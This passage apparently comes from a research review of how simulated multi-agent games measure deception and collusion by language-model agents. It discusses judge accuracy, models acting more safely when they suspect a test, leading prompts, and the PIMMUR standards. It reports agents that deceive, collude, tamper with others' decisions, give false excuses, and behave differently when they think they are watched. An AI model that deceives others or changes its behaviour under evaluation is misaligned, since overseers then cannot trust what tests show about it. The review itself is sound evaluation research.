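Researchers usually check a model judge against people. In SOTOPIA-TOM, two authors agreed on 95.8% of the items they checked. YS and colleagues also had a model from another company rejudge 360 transcripts, and its ranking of the conditions closely matched the original (correlation 0.92). This match is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but two judges can agree on a ranking and still disagree about how common leaks are.

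Nakamura and colleagues also compared Colosseum's judge with individual human raters. For each of their three raters, they used rank correlation to measure how well that rater and the judge each matched the other two raters.

| Question | Judge | Individual person |
|---|---|---|
| Did collusion occur? | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did agents try to tamper with others' decisions? | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Did agents try to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.57 | 0.53 |

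They conclude that the judge did about as well as one person, because the confidence interval for each difference included zero. But with only 36 transcripts, the check could easily have missed a real gap on the second question.

A judge that is accurate overall can also create a false difference between arms. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of deceptive games and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. True deception rates of 30% and 45% then appear as 34% and 46%, which slightly understates the difference. But suppose the true rate is 30% in both arms, and the judge wrongly flags 30% of honest games when there is a secret channel because it has more messages to misread. The measured rate is then 34% without the channel and 48% with it, although the agents deceive equally often in both arms.

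Researchers should check the judge's accuracy separately in each condition. Nakamura and colleagues had 12 transcripts from each, too few to compare error rates. People also need to check games that the judge called honest. In the Trilemma study, humans reviewed every claim labelled false or misleading, but Taraz and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed others.

### Models that suspect a test

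Agents may behave better if they think someone is testing them. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, gives some evidence of this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. If this holds more widely, simulations will underestimate unsafe behaviour in real use. But this is only a correlation, and a blatant hazard might make a model both more likely to suspect a test and more careful.

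Taraz and colleagues also found that some models often suspected they were being tested, but the suspicion did not suppress their deception. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure suspicion in Colosseum.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is hard to measure. The model may not write it down, and some companies don't release their models' full reasoning. Automatic searches for it also make mistakes. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used language models to scan transcripts for signs of this suspicion. When the researchers read the flagged transcripts, every case from a model other than Claude was a false alarm or ambiguous.

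Suspicion distorts the results most when it differs between arms. An agent that receives an unexplained secret channel might suspect a trap and behave unusually well. The experiment could then show no effect, or even a reduction in deception, even though the same channel would increase deception in ordinary use.

### Famous games and leading prompts

Models have probably also read strategy guides and transcripts for Werewolf, Avalon and Diplomacy, so an agent may be repeating a well-known tactic instead of working out what to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes validity standards for societies of language models that cover this problem. The name stands for six requirements:

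- **Profile:** the agents have different backgrounds.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another and not to statistics supplied by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they keep information between rounds.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't push them towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data about people.

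A version revised in September 2026 applies these standards to 576 simulations from 350 papers. Given the instructions, six recent models correctly identified the experiment's purpose in 65.2% of cases. Hidden-role games met the standards especially rarely. Of those with enough published detail to assess, 6.7% met the standard for unawareness and 13.3% met the standard for minimal control.

Naming an experiment when asked is easier than recognising it unprompted while playing, so the 65.2% figure does not measure how often agents think about the experiment during a game. The verdicts on minimal control are also uncertain, because GPT-5.6 classified 28% of the simulations as meeting this standard, while Gemini 3.7 classified 73% as meeting it.

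The reproductions are stronger evidence, because they changed the experiments and ran them again. In one study of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Removing that instruction cut the share of agents that believed the news from 56% to 33%. In another study, agents decided who their friends and enemies were. When the prompt spelled out all the relationships, 61% of the groups of three settled into the pattern that a well-known theory predicts, compared with 34% when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. With the relationships spelled out, agents also often named the theory in their reasoning. In a study of how social networks grow, though, a few agents still collected most of the links after the redesign.

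These standards apply to claims about human societies. The paper exempts studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves, so a Werewolf experiment can fail to meet the standards and still be a sound study of language models playing Werewolf. Problems arise when researchers generalise from such an experiment to settings where no role requires lying.

Designers can reduce these problems by renaming the roles and changing a rule so that the standard strategy fails. *The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on old texts, which can't describe experiments devised later.

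### What a controlled game can still establish

A defender of these simulations can reply that they don't need realistic rates of lying to be useful. A single clear case of an agent planning a lie, telling it and misleading another agent in a game without leaks shows that the model can do this in at least that situation. If a model never lies in a game, that doesn't show it is incapable of lying, because it may have suspected a test or had no reason to lie.

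A controlled game can also show the direction of an effect. In one version of the Trilemma office, a colleague named George asked Alice's agent for help at 4 p.m., the only time Bob had free for a first meeting. In 28 of 70 runs, her agent openly gave the appointment with George as a reason not to work with Bob. Taraz and colleagues then removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob. Her agent asked George to move the appointment, or declined it, in 58 of 62 runs, and she ended up working with Bob in all of them. The private motive therefore caused the excuse, even if such situations are rare in real offices.

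An instruction can change behavior in the same direction across models even when the models' rates differ. Each stricter confidentiality instruction reduced disclosure in all seven open-weight models. With no instruction, 8 to 17 of a model's 20 agents revealed the secret, and with the strictest instruction at most 1 did.

Deception rates changed even between two versions of the same office. In the main version, 11 of 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement, while every Kimi K3 agent made a false or misleading one. In the second version, George's request offered a ready-made excuse, which GPT-5.6 Sol used in 8 of 10 runs and Kimi K3 in at most 2. That version also had a stricter confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the change for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taraz and colleagues therefore do not claim that their rates apply elsewhere or measure a model's general tendency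 to deceive.
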